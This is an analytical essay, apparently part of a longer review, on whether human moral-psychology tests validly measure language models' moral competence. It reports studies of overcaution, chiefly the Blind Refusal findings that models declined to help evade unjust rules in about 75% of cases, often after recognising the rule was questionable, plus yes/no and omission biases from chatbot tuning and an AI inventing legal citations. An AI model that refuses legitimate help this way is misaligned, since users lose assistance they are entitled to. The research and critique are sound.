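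### Does a model need to have grown up?

Kohlberg's stages describe how moral reasoning develops as people grow up. *EMNLP* (2025), a study of language models in the role of teachers, gives the usual ages as up to nine for the preconventional level, nine to 15 for the conventional level, and 15 onwards for the post-conventional level, which many adults never reach. Children's thinking matures, and they also quarrel, make promises and learn that other people see things differently. A language model has no childhood of this kind. In ordinary pre-training, a nursery story and a chapter of Rawls may appear in the same batch of text. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* explicitly does not attribute a developmental history to models, and uses psychological terms only for systematic patterns in their answers.

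Some researchers use model size as a substitute for age. Kasat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between size and average Kohlberg stage, but no model averaged below Stage 5. The stages also did not rise steadily with size. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored lower than Ministral 8B, which is a quarter of its size. They regard this uneven order as evidence against genuine moral development. But an 8-billion-parameter model from one company is not a younger version of a 32-billion-parameter model from another, so comparing them does not show how either one developed.

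Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, are a better substitute because they belong to one model's history. But an early checkpoint that can't follow the instructions will get a P score of about 30, as GPT-3 did. As the model learns to follow instructions, its score may rise towards that of a graduate student, which will look like moral development even if only its reading has improved. To show that a model goes through Kohlberg's stages, researchers would have to find checkpoints that understand all the considerations and prefer the lower-stage ones, followed by checkpoints that understand them equally well and prefer the higher-stage ones.

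The model may still be competent even if no such sequence exists. Someone who learns chess from books at 40 can play as well as someone who learned from a grandparent at six. Kasat and colleagues expect a model with real moral reasoning to settle around Stage 4, as most adults do, but it is hard to see why a system trained in a completely different way should do so.

Because a model lacks this history, its score also lacks the support that people's scores get from rising with age and education. Kohlberg's philosophical argument for the higher stages does not depend on how anyone came to reason that way, so someone who finds it convincing can still say that GPT-4 often prefers the better considerations. But they would need evidence about models to say that GPT-4 has reached the moral maturity of a graduate student.

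### Do related tests agree?

If a test measures a real property, its scores should correlate with scores on related tests. Jung and colleagues tested models for three correlations that earlier studies had found in people, and all three were in the expected direction. Models with higher racism scores also had higher sexism scores (0.47), and models that gave more weight to authority scored higher on benevolent sexism, the idea that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43). Models that gave more weight to fairness scored lower on hostile sexism (−0.37).

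Jung and colleagues take this as confirmation that the expected relationships exist in models. But with only 17 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.48 in either direction to be significant on the usual two-sided test, and none of the three is. Several of the models are also different sizes of the same family, so they provide less information than 17 unrelated models would. Preference tuning alone could produce all three correlations. A model that had learned to reject anything that sounds prejudiced would score low on racism and both kinds of sexism, and might well endorse fairness too, without having separate attitudes to women, race and justice. The questionnaire scores also did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks.

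An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), compared two tests of the same moral concerns. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how much considerations such as loyalty matter in the abstract, while in the Moral Foundations Vignettes they judge particular acts. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave usable answers, but Gemini Pro and Llama 2 did not. According to the MINT Lab, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were about as consistent as people within each test. But the models' abstract values explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgements of particular acts, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

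Agreement among a model's answers within each test may be weaker evidence of firm values than it seems, because a habit of choosing high numbers can also produce it. Meyer and colleagues found that when nearly all the items on a questionnaire pointed in one direction, models' internal consistency was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider very good. On balanced questionnaires, the items hardly correlated.

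The results also don't justify calling the models hypocrites. People's abstract values explain at most 38% of the variation in their judgements, so we shouldn't expect a close match between a model's values and its judgements. And if a model gives almost the same answers every time on one test, there is little variation for the other test to explain. The weak correspondence is still a good reason not to assume that a model which says it values loyalty will condemn a disloyal act. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

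### Should researchers keep, adapt or replace the human tests?

Supporters of using human tests unchanged can point out that models learned from text written by people, so they may have acquired the concepts behind the tests. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers used a simple linear method to identify moral foundations in a network's internal activity. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models' scores were fairly stable across different conversational prompts. It also found that, in a charity task, models told to prioritise harm gave 39% less than models told to prioritise loyalty. Changing the values therefore changed something besides the questionnaire answers, which is the kind of causal evidence Borsboom's definition requires. But a model can represent loyalty without caring about it, and following an instruction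 about loyalty differs from valuing it without being told.

Supporters can also object that this is a double standard. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that a widely used index of human cultural values lacks measurement invariance across countries, and that the index's creator, Christian Welzel, rejects the strict requirement. It may seem unfair to demand a perfect scale for GPT-4 when psychologists compare Swedes with Egyptians on an imperfect one. Other methodologists reply that violations of invariance distort the results. The problem is likely to be worse for models, because most of the differences between them on the personality inventory came from how they used the response scale, whereas Swedes and Egyptians differ from their neighbours for broadly similar reasons.

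Researchers who want to adapt the tests keep the psychological theory but change how models answer. In *LLM Ethics Benchmark*, Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) combined the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, questions from the World Values Survey and familiar dilemmas. They asked models for a rating and an explanation, and judged the answers against human responses. Jung and colleagues also favour adaptation, but they want tasks closer to real use, such as giving advice, and would use the theory to make sure the tasks cover every part of the property. Adapting the tests lets researchers build on conceptual work that psychologists have largely done already, but they may change the format and assume that the old evidence of validity still applies. Comparing the results with human answers is also open to Kilov and colleagues' objection that agreeing with people is not the same as being competent.

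Sühr and colleagues want to start again with properties that meaningfully distinguish models. Tests designed for people have little need to cover failures that people rarely have. GPT-4 passed the US bar exam, yet a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up. Few people who know enough law to pass the exam would invent a precedent, so examiners have little need to check for it. Similarly, the DIT does not check whether relabeling the options changes a respondent's answers. Sühr and colleagues add that AI researchers can do experiments that psychologists could not do on people, such as changing the training data and seeing whether the score changes as the theory predicts.

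Kilov and colleagues' cases, in which a model has to pick out the morally relevant features from irrelevant details, are a step in this direction. But a test designed for AI is not necessarily valid. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that models' answers to a questionnaire made for them still did not match their behavior. Moral competence also differs from personality traits such as extraversion, because the standard for it is partly independent of who is being tested. For example, if a wife is hiding a debt from her husband, that is a reason not to help her lie to him, whether she asks a friend or a chatbot.

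The table shows what would remain of the DIT and the MCT under each approach.

| Part of the test | Keep the human tests | Adapt them | Replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Unchanged | Same conflicts, with varied facts and wording | New cases from the situations models face |
| Considerations and arguments | Unchanged | Shuffled, and matched for how admirable they sound | Possible material for new items |
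| P and N2 scores | Measures of moral maturity | Measures of which considerations a model prefers | Dropped |
| C-index | Measure of moral competence | Kept, with the effects of chance and taking sides separated | Only the idea of judging both sides |
| Stages | Levels of development | Labels for kinds of argument | Dropped |
| Human norms | Used for comparison | Used only after a test of invariance | Dropped |

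The evidence is weakest for treating the stages as levels of development in a model and for comparing its scores with human norms. Both depend on facts about how people grow up and how their answers vary, and nothing comparable is known about models. The MCT's arguments for and against each action are better suited to testing models. If a model accepts an appeal to rights from one side and rejects an equally good appeal from the other, it has applied its standard unevenly, even if it has no childhood or stable personality. Kohlberg's stages can't show whether the two appeals are equally good, so someone would have to judge the arguments directly.

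## When does an answer reveal what a model is capable of?

Even a test designed for language models records only what a model answered on one occasion, and that answer may understate or overstate what the model can do. Linguists had the same problem with people, which is why Chomsky separated competence from performance in 1965.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains how performance can fail to reflect competence. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of the verb. Speakers also get lost in sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory. But an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

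Developmental psychologists design experiments around this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, so they evidently expected unsupported objects to fall. A similar attempt with a chimpanzee had the opposite result. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers had human parents raise a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. After that, it was safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language as well as the means to speak.

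Haas and colleagues use "competence" and "performance" for a different contrast in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, where a system can perform well without any competence. Suppose a chatbot can tell the lie about the surprise party from the lie about the debt, but its developers have trained it to refuse every request for a lie. Its moral performance is poor because it refuses both women and one of the refusals is inappropriate, yet it may have what Haas and colleagues call moral competence. The keyword filter has good moral performance and no competence in either sense. A competence–performance gap, the difference between what a system is able to do and what it does on a given occasion, can therefore involve poor performance despite competence or good performance without it.

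### How a capable model can give a bad answer

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers readily suspect that a language model's good result came from something other than competence, but seldom ask whether a bad result hid competence. They call this omission "auxiliary oversight". They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids the question of whether a model "knows" anything. An auxiliary factor is anything outside that capacity that keeps a system from meeting the standard, like a student's nerves in an exam.

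The way a test asks for answers can affect a model's performance for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Two researchers compared ways of testing whether models are sensitive to English grammar. Models often did worse when asked to reply "1" or "2" to show which of two sentences was better than when the researchers simply checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Picking a number is an extra task that has nothing to do with grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a similar example from psychology: a base model that cannot answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right continuation.

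A model can also fail because it does only a limited amount of computation before each token. It can't solve some multi-step problems if it has to answer at once, but it can if it is allowed to write out the steps. A moral case in which three people's claims conflict could well be one of these problems. Finally, one process in a network can interfere with another. In small networks trained on a type of arithmetic, researchers found that the networks had learned a general method for solving the problems, but that answers memorised earlier still interfered with it. A trained habit of refusing might similarly stop a model from making a judgement it is capable of making.

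*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) shows how much can depend on such factors. In an earlier study, researchers asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, without describing the problem, and required it to answer "Yes" or "No" and give the number of deaths. They took the low rate of "Yes" as a sign that models which don't reason first are less inclined to minimise deaths. When Himmelreich repeated this, GPT-4o answered "Yes" in 14% of the runs and "No" in about 17%, and in the rest it refused or gave no clear answer. The model answered "Yes" every time if the prompt described the scenario in full, and 99% of the time if the prompt asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible.

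Leaving out the unclear answers would not have solved the problem, because "Yes" would then have made up 14 of 31 answers, or 45%. Himmelreich blames the safety refusals on the advisory question "Should I pull the lever?" This can't be the whole explanation, since the version with the full description apparently kept that question and got no refusals. Asking what is permissible is also a slightly different question, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. But the answers to the full description leave little doubt that GPT-4o could reach a verdict. The model also refused to endorse pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley in all four versions of that question, so it was not agreeing to every sacrifice that saves lives.

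### Fair comparisons with people

Unequal test conditions can create or hide a difference between people and models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than models on nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

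Firestone proposes three ways to compare humans and machines more fairly. Researchers can give a machine human limitations, give people a machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each, as psychologists do when they reward children with stickers and adults with money. Limiting people can change the results considerably. Image-recognition networks have labeled certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which nobody would do spontaneously. But when people had to choose from labels the networks could use, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

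Researchers running a moral test could require people to answer the trolley question with a single word and count how many decline. They could also give a model a practice question. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the related question of whether it is fair to dismiss people's errors as slips while treating every error by a model as evidence of missing competence.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

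Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave the same dilemmas to people and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. The first of their four studies used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, tested whether logically equivalent questions received equivalent answers. The second of these used everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum.

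404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a user who is on an important call when a roommate needs help. If a model answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it, its advice depends on which question the user asks. On the Reddit dilemmas, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

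Asking about both options can reveal what a model favours despite a consistent bias towards "no". Suppose a model would advise leaving the call 60% of the time without the bias, but the bias lowers the rate of "yes" answers by 20 percentage points. It then says "yes" to leaving 40% of the time and "yes" to staying 20% of the time. Someone who asked only about leaving would conclude that the model prefers staying. Counting each "no" to staying as advice to leave gives 80% for leaving, and averaging this with the 40% from the first question recovers the original 60%. This works only if the bias is equally strong for both questions.

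Cheung and colleagues also found that the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. This omission bias is harder to classify as an error than a bias toward answering "no", because many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, while no moral theory treats the word "no" as a reason.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the version tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while the base model and a version tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Chatbot tuning therefore probably introduced the biases, at least in this family of models. This doesn't show that the base model had sound moral judgement which tuning then obscured, because a model that answered at random would also show no preference for "no".

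The four chatbots are now old, but Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found widespread biases of this type in ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Reversing a question, as in the example of the roommate, can't show what caused a change in the answer, because "yes" is at once a word, a position in a list and a verdict. Huang varied these separately over 1.35 million trials on twenty dilemmas. The largest biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models strongly favoured one kind of verdict but still answered reversed questions consistently, presumably because other biases cancelled this one out. Having the models reason first changed the biases but didn't remove them.

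Huang found that models could often express a more stable judgement in a format other than yes-or-no. The models stated their decisions in free text, and a second model recorded which option each decision favoured. The results agreed well with separate ratings on a graded scale, with a median correlation of 0.87. A yes-or-no test can therefore understate how settled a model's view is, though this agreement does not show whether the view rests on good reasons.

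### Refusing to help break an unjust rule

A refusal can hide moral competence or reveal a lack of it. In *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), imaginary users asked for help evading rules that did not deserve obedience. Some rules were unfair, such as a housing association's rule charging every owner the same fee for a pool that only residents of the expensive section may use. Others came from people with no authority to make them, were reasonable in general but unfairly enforced, or had an obvious exception. Control cases involved fair rules. Pattison and colleagues gave the dataset's 1,290 cases to 18 configurations of models from seven families.

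The models did not give the requested help in 75.4% of the cases with bad rules. They helped in the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the controls, so the quality of the rule made some difference. They still refused in 59.6% of the cases that did not call for dangerous information, such as how to defeat a security system, so the danger of the information does not explain all the refusals.

To test whether models recognised what was wrong with the rules, Pattison and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply considered the specific reason against the rule. It judged that 57.5% of the replies about bad rules did, as did 56.5% of the refusals among them. The researchers conclude that models often recognise that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway.

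The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. A reply counted as engaging with the reason even if it concluded that the rule should stand, so engagement is not the same as recognition. The user's message also had to contain the facts that made the rule objectionable, so the models didn't have to discover them. Two people checked 200 of the judge's decisions and found that it marked replies as engaging too often. Its decisions that a reply did not engage were much more reliable, matching the reviewers' consensus 96% of the time. The firmest finding is therefore that in roughly four refusals out of ten, the models did not consider the reason against the rule at all. They probably did recognise it in some of the others, but the study doesn't show how many.

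Not every refusal was a moral mistake. Replies that offered sympathy or suggested a legal route were counted as refusals, and a model might reasonably suggest appealing a rule rather than evading it. Some of the definitions behind the cases are also odd. The example given for one type of "justified exception" is a driver who speeds through a school zone because he is late for work. Automated checks were supposed to remove cases where the rule was not obviously defeated, but if any like this one remained, refusing was the right answer.

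A trained refusal is an auxiliary factor when testing analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand moral reasons, because it stops the model from showing an ability it may well have. Practical competence is the disposition to act on those reasons, so the refusal is part of what a test of it should measure. The same refusal can therefore be weak evidence against analytical competence and strong evidence against practical competence. Whether models also do things they can recognise as wrong is a further question about practical competence.

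GPT-5.4 assisted with 9.7% of the bad rules when it reasoned first and 9.9% when it did not, so too little computation is unlikely to explain the low rate. A model that helps more often is not necessarily a better judge of rules. Grok-4 helped with 58% of the bad rules but also with a third of the fair ones.

A better way to test analytical competence would be to give the models the same cases and ask them whether the rule deserves obedience, without asking them for help. If GPT-5.4 could separate the fair rules from the others, its refusals would mostly reflect a policy about helping. If it couldn't, the refusals would have hidden much less analytical ability.

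### How an incapable model can give a good answer

Himmelreich's experiments also included GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. It answered "Yes" to the original trolley question every time, which seemed to show consistent support for saving the greater number. But it still answered "Yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No", so its original answers were at least partly due to a bias toward the word "Yes".

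A different test could also have overrated the models Cheung and colleagues studied. The models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required someone to act and, according to 404 Media, 99.25% of the time when it required only carrying on as before. If altruism in the test had always meant staying in a worthwhile job or keeping an existing promise, the models would have scored almost perfectly.

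Test designers can give away the answer too. Kilov and colleagues criticise earlier tests for relying on ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features. A model can respond well to a two-sentence story about an elderly neighbour's confusion even if it would never have noticed that confusion in a page of ordinary detail.

All these cases involve what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from an imitation of it by looking at outputs. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) argues that the problem arises because nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer is structured like the reasoning the answer appears to express. This is a good reason for suspicion, but a process can be unlike human reasoning and still be competent. In Millière and Rathkopf's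 example, a system that has only memorised a table of sums is not competent at addition, because it fails on new numbers, but a system with a general method is competent even if no person has ever added that way. They call the refusal to accept this "mechanistic chauvinism". For morality, the equivalent of new numbers would be unfamiliar cases in which the relevant facts change but the tempting surface cues stay the same.

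### Which of many answers is the model's?

Suppose a model advises the user to leave the call in 70 out of 100 samples. Anyone who asks once has a 30% chance of getting the opposite advice, while the majority of eleven samples will favour leaving about 92% of the time. The 30% matters to the user, who sees only one answer. Someone who wants to know what the model is capable of can learn more from the whole distribution of answers.

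If a model favours leaving because of a roommate's emergency in 70% of its answers, the split could be noise around a clear judgement or a sign that the case is close. A researcher could learn more by replacing the emergency with a lost phone charger. If the share in favour of leaving dropped to 5%, the answers would clearly depend on how serious the problem is, even though single answers vary. If it stayed at 70%, the majority would be stable but would not depend on the main reason for leaving.

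More samples reduce random variation, but they can't remove a bias that all the samples share. GPT-4o-mini's bias toward answering "Yes" would remain however many times the question was repeated. Averaging over different wordings or letting the model answer freely deals with some of these biases. Others may go unnoticed if every prompt contains the same cue.

Even the distribution of a model's answers can change. GPT-4o answered "Yes" to the original trolley question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, with the same prompt and supposedly the same version of the model. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, which is more than four standard errors given 1,000 samples on the first day and 100 on the second. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model's weights, but could not rule out other changes to the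 service.

A model's best answer, as opposed to its most common one, is evidence of capability only if chance is unlikely to produce it. On a yes-or-no question, one right answer among many attempts is no evidence, because random guessing would soon produce one too. A single excellent written analysis among a hundred poor ones is better evidence, because random guessing would not produce it. But if a person had to pick it out, the result partly reflects that person's competence.

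### When hidden competence becomes unfalsifiable

When a model fails a test, a defender can always say that it has the competence and would have shown it with a better prompt. No result could disprove this, because there is always another prompt to try. Trying many prompts also makes it more likely that a model will pass by chance. Suppose a model is guessing and has a 5% chance of passing a test with any one prompt. If someone tries 20 prompts and the results are independent, the model has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least once.

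The claim that an obstacle hid an ability can be tested if its supporters name the obstacle in advance and predict what will happen once it is removed. Psychologists did this with the chimpanzee Nim when they replaced speech with signs. Firestone describes a comparable case with machines, in which nine image-recognition networks stayed at or near chance when classifying two shapes as the same or different. People and networks chose between the same two labels, and no other limitation seemed to explain the failure, so it was reasonable to conclude that those networks lacked the ability.

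A prompt that removes an obstacle must not also give the model part of the answer. Researchers can tell a model that it may answer in a full sentence, since this only removes a restriction on format. But if they tell it to consider whether the housing association's fee is unfair, they point out the morally relevant feature, and noticing that feature is part of the competence being tested. To check for this kind of help, researchers could give the same prompt to a weaker model that had failed similar tests. If its score rose just as much, the prompt was probably supplying the answer.

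If GPT-5.4 understands which rules are unjust and only its refusal training keeps it from helping, it should separate fair from unfair rules when a user merely asks for its opinion. If it failed to do so, a defender of this explanation might reply that the training had affected its opinions as well, but that would be a new claim that needs its own test. Pattison and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so researchers could try to weaken refusal in an open model and see whether it judges new cases better.

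Others can check how an answer was elicited only if researchers keep a record. Himmelreich recommends logging an identifier that OpenAI returns with each answer, which can reveal changes to its servers. He neglected to do this in his own study. The record should also cover refusals, because an answer given under pressure after a refusal may differ from one given freely. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, models sometimes declined to answer because they were AIs, and the researchers then asked them to choose one of the options.

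| What to record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, date and server identifier | A change in the service looks like a change of moral view |
| Every prompt tried, including the failures | One lucky success looks like hidden competence |
| Full instructions, answer format and order of options | An attachment to a word or position looks like a judgement |
| Reasoning mode and any limit on its length | A lack of computation looks like a lack of understanding |
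| Temperature, number of samples and all the answers | The majority hides a frequent bad answer |
| Refusals, unclear answers and follow-up prompts | A policy about answering looks like a verdict |
| The suspected obstacle and the predicted result, written down beforehand | Any failure can be explained away later |

The researchers should also decide in advance how many prompts they will try and which new cases will count. If the model still fails after they have removed every obstacle they named, they should conclude that it probably lacks the competence. Anyone who disagrees can propose another obstacle and say what result would show that it did not cause the failure.

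## Can moral competence be measured by the quality of reasoning?

Researchers who have obtained a model's answer fairly still have to judge how good it is. Matching the popular verdict is weak evidence of moral competence, so many researchers now look at the reasons a model gives. But a model trained on thousands of moral arguments may be able to write a convincing one without basing its verdict on it.

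This is the facsimile problem, and Haas and colleagues organised their roadmap around it and two other difficulties. One is moral multidimensionality, meaning that the right answer depends on many considerations at once, and any description of a case mixes them with irrelevant details. The other is pluralism. The UAB Reporter describes this as variation in moral standards between cultures and fields of activity. Freire and colleagues describe it as a property of the models, which can produce arguments from several incompatible moral outlooks and may have no stable one of their own. A model could have either of these pluralism problems without the other. It might apply British medical ethics consistently in every country, or it might describe every country's norms accurately but follow whichever ones the last sentence of the prompt suggested.

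### Tests that an imitation should fail

Haas and colleagues recommend exposing imitation with adversarial tests, which use cases that models have not seen and in which the tempting answer is wrong. In a case similar to one of their examples, an infertile man's father donates sperm so that the man and his wife can have a child. The child would be the man's genetic half-sibling, which sounds like incest. But the donor and the wife are unrelated and never have sex, so a model that warned about inbreeding would be reacting only to the case's resemblance to incest. The model could still raise sensible worries, such as what the parents should tell the child.

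Confirmatory tests provide positive evidence that a model responds to the right facts. Researchers write a case with some morally relevant details and some irrelevant ones, then change the two kinds separately. For the woman who wants a cover story, they could replace the hidden debt with a surprise party in one version and Saturday with Sunday in another. They need both versions because a model that refuses to help with any lie would correctly ignore the new day but also ignore the new motive, while a model that reacts to any change in the text would respond to both.

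Haas and colleagues also advise researchers to repeat each case in different wordings and formats, since either can change a model's answer. For pluralism, they suggest that developing separate evaluations for different cultures may take a global initiative, but they don't propose a specific test.

### What researchers have tested so far

Most existing evaluations are much simpler. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models.

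| What the evaluation did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Asked for a verdict | 68 |
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked for a justification | 33 |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tested how models weigh the relevant features of a case | 23 |
| Tested whether models know when they need more information | 3 |
| Tested whether the justification was the real basis for the verdict | 0 |

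All the papers used prepackaged cases, with the possible exception of an interactive study in which the model had to find the important details itself. Kilov and colleagues explain that writers of such cases keep only the details that matter, use words such as "steal" and "save", and end with a question that makes clear that there is a dilemma. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1%. The figure is rhetorical, but a user who asks for advice about a difficult week at work will not have done this editing.

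The last row of the table concerns the facsimile problem. A researcher could test a justification by changing the fact it cites. If a model refuses to write the cover story on the grounds that the husband is also liable for the debt, the researcher can make the wife solely liable and ask again. A second refusal would prove little, since the lie may be wrong for other reasons. But if the model cited the husband's liability again, it would not be reasoning from the facts it was given.

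### Why people's approval is weak evidence

Seven of the surveyed papers used a version of the moral Turing test, in which people judge moral answers without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. One of these, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), compared how GPT-4 and undergraduates from an introductory philosophy course explained why ten actions were or were not wrong. Five of the actions were harmful, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.

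The researchers chose the best student answers from a pool of 68 respondents but took GPT-4's first answer each time. They also told GPT-4 to stay under 600 characters, because its answers had been much longer. With that limit, GPT-4's answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers.

A sample of 286 US adults then compared the answers. They judged GPT-4's answers more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair, and agreed with them more often. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. A rater's score for each quality was the number of pairs in which they preferred GPT-4 minus the number in which they preferred the student. The median overall score was 1.4, which, without ties, corresponds to preferring GPT-4 in 5.7 of ten pairs and the student in 4.3. Aharoni and colleagues describe the effect as large, but their measure of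 its size depends more on how widely the raters shared the preference than on how strong it was.

After the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of the raters identified the computer's answer more than half the time. About 70% mentioned word choice, and about 70% mentioned length. These differences could also have influenced the earlier ratings, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that they did.

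Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) report two studies in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. In the first, raters slightly preferred a GPT model's explanations to those of ordinary people. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, they considered GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about as nuanced.

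An early version of the paper, quoted in Scientific American, concluded that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title refers more cautiously to perceived expertise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the magazine that such findings should be treated sceptically because the column's questions are so difficult. Raters who could not answer a question well themselves may not recognise a good answer.

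The raters in both studies saw only finished texts, so they could not tell whether GPT-4o would have changed its advice if an important fact had been different, or whether it would have identified that fact in a longer, messier letter. Developers also train chatbots to write answers that people prefer, so the raters' preference for them is unsurprising.

Researchers can reduce the influence of style. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing before comparing the two on 20 dilemmas. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show what the advice depends on. Hiding the source also matters, because *A moral Turing test* (2026) found that people agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who wrote them.

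### Scoring the parts of moral reasoning separately

Kilov and colleagues asked their raters more specific questions. Assessors compared two responses at a time, from models or people, on each of the study's five dimensions, from picking out the relevant features to saying what further information would help. A Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into an estimate of skill, $\beta$, for each respondent:

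$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

The researchers set $\beta$ to zero for the human responses, so a model with a $\beta$ of 0.33 would beat those responses 58% of the time.

The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published datasets and 590 assessors. The second used 586 assessors and 12 new cases, which were based on naturalistic stories from an unpublished collection and had the relevant facts buried among irrelevant ones. The table converts the estimates for picking out relevant features into the chance that an assessor would prefer the model's response to the human one.

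| Model | Published vignettes | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

In the first experiment, no model's responses were significantly worse than the human responses on any dimension. In the second, the models were weaker at picking out and weighting the relevant features. They gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than people at saying what else one would need to know. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard vignettes overestimate models' abilities because they don't require models to notice what matters.

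This is plausible, but the second experiment changed several things at once. Models could not have memorised the new cases, and the researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words from them. Most of the assessors now lived in the UK instead of North America. Researchers would need to give the same assessors the same cases with and without the irrelevant details to isolate the effect of those details.

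The comparison also favored the human responses, because the researchers selected the best response to each case from several people but used each model's first response. A model that fell below this standard might still have done better than most participants.

The second experiment also included professional philosophers, but the assessors did not rate them above the other people on any dimension. Training in moral philosophy may help little with everyday cases, or lay assessors may be unable to recognise what it adds, in which case their ratings of the models are less informative too. The assessors also did not agree very closely. On average, 73% sided with the majority on a given comparison. With about ten assessors per comparison, random choices would have put roughly 62% on the majority side.

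### Grading against experts' criteria

Experts can instead decide in advance what a good response should contain. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) pairs 1,000 moral dilemmas with 23,018 criteria that experts wrote for judging responses. A typical criterion is that the response lists everyone the decision would affect. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults such as harmful advice. Another language model decides which criteria a response meets, and the score reflects their weights. Strong models score only about 60% to 75%.

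In a summary for the company Scale AI, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) present the benchmark as addressing whether models reason coherently or merely comply on the surface. A checklist partly addresses this, because a response can't meet a specific criterion just by sounding wise. But it records only which points the response makes, and a model could make all of them while basing its verdict on something else.

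*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that the low scores underestimate the models. The experts had listed criteria, while the models had written open-ended analyses, and a good analysis does not mention everything that might be relevant. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the experts' lists the models' criteria covered.

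| Model | Experts' criteria covered by the model's own list | Experts' criteria met by its open-ended analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

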